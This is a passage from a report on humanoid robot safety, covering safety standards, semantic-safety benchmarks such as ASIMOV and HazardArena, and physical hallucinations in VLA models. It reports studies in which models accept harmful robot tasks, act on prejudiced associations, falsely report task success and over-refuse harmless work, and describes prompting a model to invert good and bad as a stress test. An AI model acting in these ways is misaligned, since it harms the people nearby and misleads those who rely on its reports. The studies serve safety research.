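In the United States, R15.08-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots, already comes closer to covering walking robots. Prather and Keller found that it was the only safety standard that did not exclude machines with actively controlled stability. It doesn't mention how a robot moves, so a humanoid could count as a mobile base with arms attached. The standard requires stable operation during travel and includes ways to check it, but the only cause of tipping it covers is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. A robot that passed this check could still fall over because of a software error or a wet floor. In September 2026 the American trade association A3 completed the R15.08 series with a part on users' responsibilities in daily operation, according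 to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

The international counterpart for mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, is still a working draft. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) lists it among the standards for dynamically stable robots, apparently by mistake, since ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* explicitly excludes such robots. A humanoid trunk on a wide wheeled base would fall under this draft, and the same trunk on legs would fall under ISO 25785-1. Which standard applies therefore depends on how the robot stays upright rather than on whether it resembles a person.

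### In the hospital corridor

Patients and visitors walk through a hospital corridor, so it is not an industrial environment, and neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 25785-1 covers a robot there. The hospital's laundry may well be an industrial environment if only staff can enter. A different standard would then apply to a humanoid carrying clean sheets to a ward once it left the laundry, even though its hardware and software stayed the same.

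The relevant standard in the corridor is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition is for personal care robots, and a robot porter carrying sheets may not be one. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is clearer because it includes both personal and commercial uses, and handing a visitor a cup of water would be a commercial one. It excludes industrial and medical uses.

Lifting a patient out of bed is harder to match to a standard. Prather and Keller cite a similar task, helping an elderly person out of bed, as one that existing rules for collaborative robots don't cover. The scope of ISO 10218-1 (ISO, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, 2025) also excludes lifting and carrying people. If the robot is legally a medical device, the revised ISO 13482 will not apply either, and the maker will need to use medical standards. A hospital that buys one humanoid to fetch water, carry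 sheets and help patients stand may therefore need separate evidence for each job.

ISO is also drafting ISO 25874, which covers what industrial and service robots have in common. Machine safety standards form a hierarchy. A type A standard such as ISO 12100 gives general principles, a type B standard covers one aspect of safety across many kinds of machine, and a type C standard covers one kind of machine in detail. ISO 25874 is planned as a type B standard, while ISO 25785-1 and ISO 26058-1 are type C.

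ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements* excludes industrial robotics covered by ISO 10218 and service robotics covered by ISO 13482, which together make up most of the field. Read literally, it would apply mainly to robots that fall between the two. This may limit its use as a common standard for a robot that works in both the laundry and the corridor. The draft also excludes lifting people, so it wouldn't cover a robot lifting a patient in bed.

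### In the home

For household robots, ISO 25785-1 refers readers to ISO 13482. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 calls for designers to minimise instability, "e.g. overturning, falling, or excessive leaning", that results from a failure or foreseeable misuse. For details, it refers to ISO 7176-1 and 7176-2, which, as Prather and Keller point out, are about the stability of wheelchairs. The references for a walking household robot therefore lead to a test for a machine that stands still when its power is off.

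IEC 63310, a standard for robots that assist people in daily life, is no more help. It recommends that robots that move on something other than wheels should be able to finish their intended tasks, but a robot could arguably meet that recommendation and still fall on the sofa after delivering the water.

The revised ISO 13482 will be more modern, but it has drawn criticism before publication. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, accepts that it covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different conditions of use. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee objects that it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. The last objection is a little unfair, since ISO cannot enforce any standard and leaves that to governments and customers.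 The other two are more serious, because two makers could each carry out a careful risk assessment, reach opposite conclusions about whether a robot should hand hot water to a seated person, and both follow the standard.

Limits for homes would also need evidence from older people, who are likely to be among the main users of household robots. The pain measurements behind the industrial contact limits came from healthy adults. Engineers have to test with older users to learn how long someone with arthritis needs to take the weight of a full cup, or whether someone with poor hearing notices the robot's warning that it is about to let go.

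The IEEE group's own list of priorities has a similar weakness. For general-purpose home assistants, the top risks it lists are privacy, cybersecurity, overreliance and the robot's limited abilities in cluttered rooms. Physical safety is not among them, although the group warns in the same report that a falling humanoid could trap a toddler. The group does list physical safety for robots that support elderly and disabled people, but a robot sold as a general assistant will often work in a home with an elderly person too.

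### What the IEEE group proposes

The study group, which had more than 60 members according to The Robot Report, made proposals on classification, stability and interaction with people. It decided not to define "humanoid". A strict definition raises questions such as whether the robot needs a head, while a loose one includes any machine with a single humanlike feature. In their report, Prather and Keller suggest grading all robots on several scales instead.

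On the mobility scale, a fixed arm is at level 0, a robot on a stable wheeled base at 1, one that balances at 2, one that can also take steps at 3, and one that can hold on to a handrail at 4. Another scale describes the people nearby, with trained workers at level 2, untrained people at 3, and children, elderly people and patients at 4. The robot with the cup is at mobility level 3 everywhere, but the people around it are at level 2 in the factory and level 4 in a frail person's home.

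A third scale grades what the robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0 it cuts the power. At level 1 it brakes its joints, and at level 2 it curls up, regardless of what is around it. At level 3 it looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe position. At level 4 it always works so that a collapse would not endanger anyone. Level 2 would not be enough for the robot with the cup, since it would spill the water while curling up. With scales like these, a committee could require level 3 or 4 of any walking robot near vulnerable people without deciding whether it is a humanoid.

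Such categories can soon become hard to apply, as the scale for machine learning shows. A planner that chooses among conventionally programmed skills is at level 2. Level 4 is for robots that learn everything end to end, or whose processes all run under a policy that keeps learning. A VLA that stops learning once the maker has installed it doesn't fit either level well. The group presents all its scales as examples for a later committee.

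Prather and Keller start by noting that stability has no agreed definition. A control engineer calls a system stable if it settles into an equilibrium. For a humanoid, the word usually means staying on its feet, or at least managing the risk of falling as a person would. They recommend developing repeatable tests, then using them to set safety thresholds. Their examples include pushing a standing robot, making it walk over uneven ground, loading it with weights and knocking it over to see how it lands. In another proposed test, the robot hands something to a person while testers measure the forces between them and how close the robot comes to losing its balance. This is almost exactly the situation with the cup, and no published standard contains such a test for humanoids.

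The group would divide the work among three organisations. ASTM, an American standards body that specialises in testing, would lead on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. In the cup example, ASTM might specify how hard a tester pulls on the robot's outstretched hand. IEEE might define how to calculate the remaining margin before the robot tips over. ISO would decide how large that margin must be when someone is sitting in front of the robot. The division makes sense, but ISO's threshold would depend on work by the other two, and the three organisations don't share a timetable.

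The proposals on human interaction are the least developed. A humanlike body encourages people to trust the robot too much, for example by assuming that a robot handing them a cup will notice if they don't have a firm hold on it. In HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, a working group is asking experts for basic information on distance, touch, gaze, pointing, gestures, tone of voice and timing. People use several of these signals, often without noticing, when they hand each other a cup. The group wants to produce common terms and technical specifications, but it is still gathering the knowledge it needs to write them.

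### What China's standards measure

China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids, described in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements. One of these is general, and the other four cover perception, planning, movement and handling objects. The sixth standard specifies a simulated test environment so that different companies can run the same tests.

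Most of the published figures are *performance requirements*, which set how well a robot must do its job. A *safety requirement* limits the harm a robot may do or the likelihood of that harm. Prather and Keller treat safety as a minimum that a robot either meets or fails, and performance as something to measure and compare.

| Figure in the Chinese standards | Mainly about |
|---|---|
| At least 90% success in grasping rigid objects with one arm | Performance |
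| At least 85% success with soft or fragile objects | Performance |
| At least 95% accuracy in extracting and combining information | Performance |
| A top walking speed of at least 1 metre per second, without a load on flat ground | Performance |
| Moving loads of 15 kg or more (recommended) | Performance |
| At least 200 updates a second on the robot's own posture and joints | Performance, but needed for balance |
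| A new whole-body movement calculation at least every 20 milliseconds | Performance, but needed for balance |
| No more than 0.5 metres per second near people (recommended) | Safety |

Meeting one kind of requirement can make the other harder to meet. A stronger arm can move 15 kg more easily but can also press harder on someone's chest. A robot has to be able to walk at 1 metre per second to meet one figure, but should stay at half that speed near people to follow another. It can do both only if it reliably recognises when a person is near.

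The success rates also can't serve as a limit on scalds, because they don't distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. A robot that fetches ten drinks a day and grasps the cup successfully 90% of the time will still fail about once a day. Many of those failures will be harmless, for example when the fingers close on air and the robot tries again, but in others the cup may slip out of the hand above somebody's lap.

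Beijing Daily calls 0.5 metres per second a safety red line, but also describes it as the recommended maximum. It is about half an adult's strolling pace. An average humanoid moving at that speed would still exceed the industrial contact limit for the chest, and a fall would be hardly any gentler than at a higher speed. A shared speed figure is useful to designers and buyers, but following it is not enough to make a walking robot safe beside someone in a chair.

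ISO's first international standard for legged robots is also about performance. CCTV's *全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026) reported its publication on 1 September 2026, with Chinese experts leading the work. It is Part 5 of a series on the performance of service robots and gives methods for evaluating how legged robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, as well as their perception, interaction and decision-making. A buyer can use it to compare two humanoids on the same kind of staircase, but it does not set how close a person may stand to them.

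In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028 and opened the draft plan to public comment until 23 September. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists subjects including capability grades, unique identification codes for robots, industrial uses, safety governance, ethics and assessments of social impact. The ministry also wants more than 200 companies to promote and apply the standards. By June 2026, ISO had a committee draft, *Humanoid robot datasets* (2026), which covers the quality, security and privacy of data for humanoids. Many of the new standards will deal with data, parts or terminology, so the number of standards is a poor measure of safety.

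### Whether to write standards now or wait

E Lei heads standards work at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which led the drafting of the Chinese standard on movement. E told Beijing Daily that mass production usually comes before standards in traditional industries, but that the authorities wanted to guide humanoid companies early. E compares a standard interface to a universal screw hole in a car. With a standard interface, a company that makes robot hands no longer has to study every robot they might be attached to, which lowers its costs. E says the figures are "a floor, not a ceiling" and leave companies free to choose their technology.

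Buyers have their own reasons to want early standards. AgriTechTomorrow reports that the lack of safety rules and technical standards is one of the barriers to wide adoption mentioned most often, and that users currently bear the risk of injury and damage from falls. Without a common test, a factory manager comparing two robots has only the makers' own figures. Prather and Keller think manufacturers suffer too, because each has to prove from scratch that its robot is safe enough.

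Humanoids may also be working outside safety cages before the standards are ready. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected them to leave their cages within 18 months, by about April 2028. On Novanta's timetable, ISO 25785-1 would arrive a few months later, and only for workplaces. Koetsier also quotes Erikk Cass of the AI data company iMerit, who thinks humanoids are about ten years behind self-driving cars in the systems for learning from failures. Cass's employer gives him an interest in that estimate, but in a home with children, pets and half-hidden objects, robots will plainly meet situations that no committee has listed.

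The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which designs will last. The Chinese planning standard had no foreign equivalent to build on, according to its public description. A figure such as 200 updates a second reflects how current robots keep their balance. According to E, robots with a lower rate can barely move, or move too awkwardly to work. That may be true of today's robots, but a future design with springier legs might need fewer updates and still have to meet the figure. Revision is also slow, and took eight years for ISO 10218.

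Early standards also favour whoever helps write them. E's centre develops robots itself, including the Tiangong Ultra. E says the figures came from repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and users. Those discussions make the figures realistic, but makers have little reason to agree to a minimum that their own products fail. The same concern applies to a request by Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, who has asked American policymakers for voluntary, industry-led standards instead of binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique notes that this would also serve Agility's commercial interests.

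Prather and Keller want to keep gaining experience with humanoids around people while developing tests, rather than block all use until dedicated standards exist. Developing tests first seems most sensible, because a test of what happens to a person is less likely to become outdated than a rule about how the robot works inside. Testers could put a dummy in a chair, cut the robot's power while it is handing over an object, and measure what hits the dummy. The same test would work whether the robot has legs or wheels, and with whatever controller it has in five years. A committee could adopt the test before anyone knows what the pass mark should be, then use the first results to help set it.

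## Recognising dangerous instructions and situations

*Semantic safety* means avoiding harm that one can foresee only by understanding what objects, people and instructions mean. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a large set of common-sense constraints that nobody could list in full. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or give peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

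Collision avoidance deals only with distances, speeds and forces, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, treats it as a separate, lower-level system. Semantic safety also differs from training a chatbot to refuse harmful text. A request for bomb-making instructions is dangerous because of what it asks for, but whether "bring me that cup" is dangerous depends on the robot's surroundings.

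Three variants of the example make different demands on the robot:

- **The seated person is a toddler.** The robot has to recognise a small child and know that toddlers grab things and scald easily. It should keep the cup out of reach and call an adult. Cold water in a plastic beaker would be fine, so a rule against serving toddlers would be too broad.
- **The cup is cracked.** The request and the recipient are both harmless, and the only evidence is a thin line that may face away from the camera. Refusing would be a poor response, since the robot could simply use another cup.
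- **The liquid is bleach.** In a cup, it looks like water. The robot might work it out from an open bottle on the counter, or ask if it isn't sure. But an adult who wants the bleach bottle to clean the bath should get it.

A robot needs to see the detail that makes an instruction or situation dangerous, know why it matters and choose a sensible response. Most tests measure only some of these abilities.

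### How ASIMOV turns accidents into questions

Researchers can't safely stage scenes such as a child next to a running chainsaw to test a robot, so Sermanet's team at Google DeepMind generated images of such scenes for a benchmark called ASIMOV. The team started with video frames of ordinary homes and offices. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that handles text and images, proposed a change that would add danger, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new image, each with good, neutral and bad instructions. The context affects whether an instruction is acceptable. For example, cutting a table leg with a chainsaw is reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

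Other questions come from a US database of injuries treated in about 100 hospital emergency departments. Gemini turned records from 2023 into short first-person scenes, such as a 68-year-old woman about to climb on a chair to reach a high shelf. To make a question harder, a language model added a detail that reversed the right answer. A third group presents ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

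In the ASIMOV benchmark, a model decides whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is the share of its answers that match human judgements. ASIMOV contains about 2.9 million instructions, but almost all are machine-generated training material. The validation set has 2,273, of which people labelled 1,140. The team acknowledges that a model can answer many of the picture questions without looking at the picture, because an instruction such as swinging a chainsaw around is undesirable in any kitchen. The team therefore collected 59 everyday scenes by hand, with instructions such as "Place finger under this", where the right answer depends on what "this" refers to in the picture.

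### Writing a constitution for a robot

In the same process, Gemini took each bad instruction and wrote a rule that would prevent it, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A *robot constitution* is a list of such rules in ordinary language, which developers put at the start of the model's prompt. A program assembles the list from the generated rules, adding a rule only if the list doesn't already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict.

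A language model then revises the rules by repeatedly generating a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result and writing an amendment to deal with it. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which would stop a robot surgeon from operating. An amendment lets the surgeon minimise harm instead.

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, first with the model working normally. In a second condition, they prompted it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution.

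| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3% is the average in the last row. Under normal conditions, the model scored only four points higher with the 128 rules than with no rules, and less than three points higher than with Asimov's three laws from 1942. Nearly all of the benefit came when the model had been instructed to judge badly. Even that comparison is biased towards the constitutions, because the researchers asked whether an instruction was undesirable when there was no constitution, but whether it broke the rules when there was one. A model can check an instruction against written rules whatever it has been told about good and bad.

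### Newer questions and newer models

The successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which is the benchmark from Jindal and colleagues mentioned earlier, has 319 written injury scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images that test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. The team discarded scenarios on which human raters disagreed too much. This makes the answers more reliable but removes some of the borderline cases in which a household robot would most need good judgement.

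GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, leading models in September 2025, picked the most likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They did worse at judging how an action would affect the danger, with a top score of 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower in videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. Smaller, faster models, which are easier to run on a robot, generally scored lower than the large ones.

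Models did worst on the images with physical limits. A model might be told that its gripper is a simple clamp and that it must not lift anything that would rotate out of it, and then have to point to a safe place to grasp an object. Even the best model broke the stated limit in 38.6% of cases. A planner with this weakness could correctly identify hot water as a scalding hazard and still choose a grip that lets the cup tip over.

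Google reports that Google DeepMind's much newer planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 from July 2026, was better at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby than its predecessor and other leading models. After stopping a humanoid because someone was near, it resumed work only once the area was clear. According to Parada, ASIMOV-Agentic, the benchmark for refusing unsafe calls mentioned earlier, also measures whether the planner can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. For example, it should ask if it can't identify the liquid in a cup.

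These are the developer's results on its own benchmarks, and its terms of use are more cautious. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. That exclusion seems to clearly cover carrying boiling water to a person.

### When the robot misjudges the person

A robot that has to take account of who a person is may do so in a prejudiced way. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) gave language models unfinished sentences about a robot's work. One robot had to rate its trust in a co-worker as low, medium or high, and another had to choose how far to stand from someone. The researchers inserted descriptions of people by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age, then calculated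 the probability the model assigned to each answer.

This part of the study used GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and Mistral 7B, a small open model. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as "mute", "blind" or "gypsy". Mistral assigned a probability of at least 70% to the answer that a Palestinian, Muslim or Middle-Eastern person was a high security risk. GPT-3.5 also predicted that an autistic person would want the robot to stay far away. A robot that acted on this prediction might leave a cup out of the person's reach.

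The models had to choose from a fixed list, which had no option for saying that someone's religion has no bearing on security. The researchers also supplied personal details irrelevant to the task, to see what would happen if developers allowed it. The results are good evidence of prejudiced associations in those two models, but they don't measure how often robots discriminate.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes a test of four chatbots available in December 2023. In the second part of the test, researchers proposed dangerous, violent or unlawful tasks, and the models accepted some of them, including taking away people's mobility aids and sexual predation. Those models are long out of date, but the problem persists. The survey reports newer simulations in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions in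 text, 25% when they had to write a program for the robot, and 18 to 19% when they commanded the arm directly. On a real arm, GPT-6 Astra brought about the harmful outcome in all five tasks tried. Each task was tried only once, so the results show that this can happen but give little indication of how often.

### From correct answers to safe actions

Four conditions must hold before a model's high scores on safety questions imply that a robot under its control will act safely. The questions must resemble what the robot will encounter. The model must detect danger without being asked about it. Its assessment must determine what the robot does, and the robot's body must then carry out the action the model selected. If each condition held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times out of three.

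The questions only partly resemble a robot's work. The injury records describe what people did with ladders, knives and hot irons, not what a humanoid might do with them. The drop in performance from text to video is also worrying, because a robot gets its information mainly from cameras.

Noticing danger unprompted is harder than answering a question about it, because the question is a hint. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 safety risks. A model received camera images and chose one action at a time from 18 skills, such as opening a cupboard or placing an object. Safety was checked at the moment it mattered, so a model that put an apple on a dirty plate and wiped the plate afterwards failed, even though the kitchen looked fine at the end.

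GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks, but only 33.8% with every safety condition met. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.8% and 42.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3% and 38.8%. All three had a general reminder to consider hazards. Gemini took 90.5% of the precautions needed after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but only 30.3% of those needed before one, such as checking a cup for cracks before pouring. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can infer the later precautions from the list of its own past actions, but has to spot the earlier ones in the scene.

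When told exactly which conditions to meet, Gemini and GPT-4o met more than 91% of them. The models mostly knew how to take a precaution but failed to recognise that one was needed. They date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages probably don't describe current planners. The simulation also had no moving people, such as toddlers.

The link between judgement and movement is most doubtful in VLAs. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of scenes that require almost the same movement, but only one scene in each pair is dangerous. In one pair, the task is to put a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. If the robot completes the first task and refuses the second, lack of skill can't explain the difference. The researchers trained four VLAs only on harmless demonstrations, then tested them on both versions of ten tasks.

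As the VLAs got better at the harmless tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. After training, π0, the strongest of the four, completed 36% of the harmless tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. Failures on the dangerous tasks were rarely signs of caution. Chen and colleagues found that in 61% of the dangerous runs, π0 reached the point just before harm became hard to reverse. On a real Franka arm, it completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones.

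Nobody had shown these models how to decline, so the result was arguably built into the experiment. However, developers commonly train VLAs this way, on recordings of successful tasks. They might hope that the language model inside a VLA would contribute its knowledge that power banks don't belong on stoves, but in these tests that knowledge had little visible effect on the arm.

A robot can make the wrong movement even after a correct decision. *OGAM* (2026) tested OpenVLA, an open model, on 87 generated instructions. Of these, 24 were feasible, and a planner could reasonably have approved all 24, but OpenVLA completed none. In 43 runs it carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead, and 13 runs produced hazards that nobody had requested. It knocked over a wine bottle, dropped a bowl from a height, and turned on a stove and left it unattended.

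### Rules, training or a second model

People can read written rules and adapt them to each site. A factory can tell its robots to freeze when someone approaches, a rule that a hospital couldn't use. But rules need interpretation. In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model with a constitution objected to cutting a banana because the banana counted as a fragile item. The best constitution was also about 298,000 characters long, which slows the model down and is more than most owners would ever check.

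In IS-Bench, precise instructions for each scene worked very well, but a general reminder did not. Nobody can write such instructions for every kitchen in advance, and a rule against using cracked cups only helps if the robot detects the crack.

Developers can instead train the model itself. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind gave its planner additional training on ASIMOV-type questions, but the planner then performed about as well as the general model Gemini 2.0 Flash. Chen and colleagues trained on movements rather than answers, adding demonstrations in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, approaches the object and returns to a safe position. The table shows how often π0 then completed each task on the real arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby.

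| Task | Harmless, before | Dangerous, before | Harmless, after | Dangerous, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning agents | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Throwing away valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |

This is the most encouraging result among the three remedies. But zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The refusals in training also came from the same kinds of scenario as the test, so the model may have learned to recognise those scenarios without learning much about danger. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in tasks whose safe and dangerous versions look almost identical, including the handover to a baby, and water and bleach in a cup look even more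 alike.

Training can also make a robot refuse too often. A robot that never moves would get a perfect score on dangerous tasks, so tests should also include harmless tasks. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) includes safe control scenes, and the models it tests include a VLA with safety training from the LIBERO-Safety project.

The third remedy is a separate model that checks each action and can block it. Sermanet and colleagues propose making this model a physically independent "safety brain". They tested the idea on seven dangerous driving commands, and with suitable prompts the checking model caught all seven. A checker that rejected everything would have scored just as well, because the test included no safe commands.

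Chen and colleagues measured both missed dangers and false alarms. Their checker, Qwen3-VL-32B, looked at the scene and the instruction and could make the robot arm hold still. It caught 93% of the dangers to people but also flagged 22% of the harmless cases in that category. At that rate, someone who asks for ten drinks a day would have about two needlessly blocked, and might soon switch the checker off. It caught none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a wallet. Holding still may also be unsafe when a humanoid is already leaning over someone's lap with a hot cup.

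The remedies can partly compensate for each other. For example, the checker missed every threat to property, but the trained π0 threw away no valuables on the real arm. Google DeepMind compares its own layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. However, layers that all rely on the same camera image can fail together. If bleach looks like water in that image, the planner, the VLA and the checker can all mistake it for water, so keeping the bleach in a locked cupboard would be safer.

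## When a robot acts on something that is not there

Robots sometimes act on things that don't exist, for example by closing their fingers on the empty counter where a cup usually stands. These errors are the *physical hallucinations* defined earlier, and they can concern an object, a state or a result. A robot that mistakes bleach for water makes a different kind of error, because the liquid it misidentifies is in the cup.

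Researchers define "hallucination" in different ways. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, count a plan as hallucinated if it mentions an object that isn't in the scene or a state that an object can't have. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply the term to movement. Their "state hallucination" occurs when a VLA carries on as if it had achieved something, such as a grasp, when it hasn't. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the term for movements that violate physical laws or exceed the robot's own limits, such as reaching through a solid obstacle. The same robot could do well on one definition and badly on another, so a "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers counted.

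### Four errors about one cup

| Error about | Physical hallucination | Similar failure of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| An object | The robot grasps at a cup that isn't there | A broken depth camera places a real cup ten centimetres too far left |
| A state | It carries an empty cup to the chair as if it were full | It fills the cup but spills the water on the way |
| Its own abilities | It reaches for a cup half a metre beyond its arm | A weak motor stops the arm short of a cup within reach |
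| A result | It reports a delivery while the cup is still on the counter | It registers that the delivery failed and reports success in order to mislead |

A hallucination differs from a sensor fault, where the data are wrong and repairing the camera solves the problem. When a model hallucinates, the data may be correct, but the model draws the wrong conclusion from them or moves the robot without using them. The third case fits the definition least well, because the cup on the high shelf is real but the robot cannot reach it.

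Lee and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from ordinary failed grasps by whether the gripper touched the object. When a robot is asked to carry a cup to a chair, touching the cup and losing it is a failed grasp, while closing the gripper on empty air is a hallucination. A failed grasp can still turn into a hallucination if the robot then walks on to the chair with nothing in its hand.

A false report is a lie only if the system registered that the delivery had failed and reported success in order to deceive, and behaviour alone rarely shows that. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found false success reports from simulated robots that had made no progress. The model may have misjudged the scene, or it may use "done" as a routine way to end a task, and the test could not show which. Engineers need to know, because better cameras won't help if the model reports success by routine.

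### Requests for things that are not there

People often send robots to the wrong place to look for things. *VLN-NF* (2026) cites a 2002 experiment in which people misremembered where an object was about once in seven attempts. "Bring me the cup from the counter" implies that there is a cup on the counter, and a model trained to be helpful tends to treat that as true.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how readily this happens, using 12 language models and 2,574 tasks in two simulated environments. Each model received a household task and a written list of the objects in the scene, and had to turn them into a formal goal for the robot. The researchers then created mismatches by mentioning an absent object in the task, removing a needed object from the list, renaming objects, or replacing the whole scene with an unrelated one.

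Models included absent objects in their goals most often when the scene was unrelated to the task. In the harder environment, VirtualHome, absent objects made up 1.0% of the objects in GPT-4o's goals when task and scene matched, and 36.8% when they didn't. The share rose from 2.1% to 14.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from zero to 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with its reasoning mode on (36.0%) than off (18.4%). When the researchers removed both the soap and the washing machine from a laundry task, models tended to drop the soap from their goals but keep the washing machine, probably because washing clothes and washing machines often appear together in training text.

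Some of these errors are milder than the word "hallucination" suggests. A model also counted as hallucinating if it wrote "bucket" where the list had "pail", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst result in VirtualHome, 31.0%, came from such renaming. A plan can also be absurd without any hallucination. Asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, one model planned to turn on the shower. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and they wrote goals without moving anything.

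*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on photographs from robot datasets, paired with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Examples include fetching a rubber duck from a scene without one and putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a Google planner built for robots, declined only 16.5%. On average, the models declined 41.3% of requests for missing objects, but only 2.6% of ambiguous ones, such as a request for "the block" when there were several. As with Gemini 2.5 Flash, more reasoning made the results worse, perhaps because it gives a model more room to find a workaround.

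In 430 of GPT-5.4's failures, it invented a target. In another 287, it planned to search for the object and then act, which the benchmark also counts as a failure. Counting these plans as failures seems harsh, since a helpful person who finds no cup on the counter looks in the cupboard. The plan is dangerous only if the robot still acts after finding nothing.

### Habits from training scenes

VLAs learn mostly from demonstrations in which the object is where it should be. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from a familiar simulated scene, and the robot still reached for the bottle's usual spot and grasped the air. When they put the bottle back and replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made nearly the same movement as before.

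The second result suggests that the instruction had hardly mattered. *LangForce* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained a VLA without any instructions. Its success rate across 24 kinds of simulated kitchen task was 44.6%, against 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions. If each training scene always goes with one task, a model can learn what to do from the picture alone. A robot that has only fetched cups from a particular counter may fetch a cup when someone asks for the newspaper.

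*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how strong such habits are in eight VLAs. The study kept the scenes unchanged and rewrote the instructions so that they were impossible to carry out. Some contradicted themselves, and others named an absent object, misdescribed how objects were arranged or demanded something physically impossible. Each model received 1,413 of these instructions from five starting states. The models still completed the original, familiar task in 22.5% to 77.2% of runs, depending on the model. When the instruction named an absent object, the average was 64.3%. In the kitchen, someone might ask for a thermos flask that isn't there and get an open cup of hot water instead.

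The remaining runs were often failed attempts that look like refusals in a results table. Hou and colleagues compared each one with a run in which the same model had succeeded with a valid instruction. Where only the impossible instruction led to failure, the robot's hand still made, on average, 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the old target. The researchers call this *failed persistence*. A test that records only the end result can't distinguish a refusal from an arm that moves most of the way to someone's lap and then fumbles.

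### How one missed grasp spreads

A robot that misses the cup can try again if it notices. If it doesn't notice, it bases every later step on the same error. Lee and colleagues counted these steps in two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5 (a successor of π0), on simulated pick-and-place tasks, some with altered lighting and backgrounds. The table shows the share of runs in which each error occurred at least once, before and after a retraining method described below.

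| Error | OpenVLA, before | OpenVLA, after | π0.5, before | π0.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the gripper on air | 70.0% | 44.0% | 39.0% | 22.9% |
| Carries nothing towards the destination | 38.0% | 20.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Opens an empty gripper there | 16.0% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

π0.5 usually broke off after an empty grasp, while OpenVLA carried on more than half the time. Shortly before the errors, the models gave less weight to the parts of the image that showed the gripper and the object, and more to the background. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that misplaced attention causes the error.

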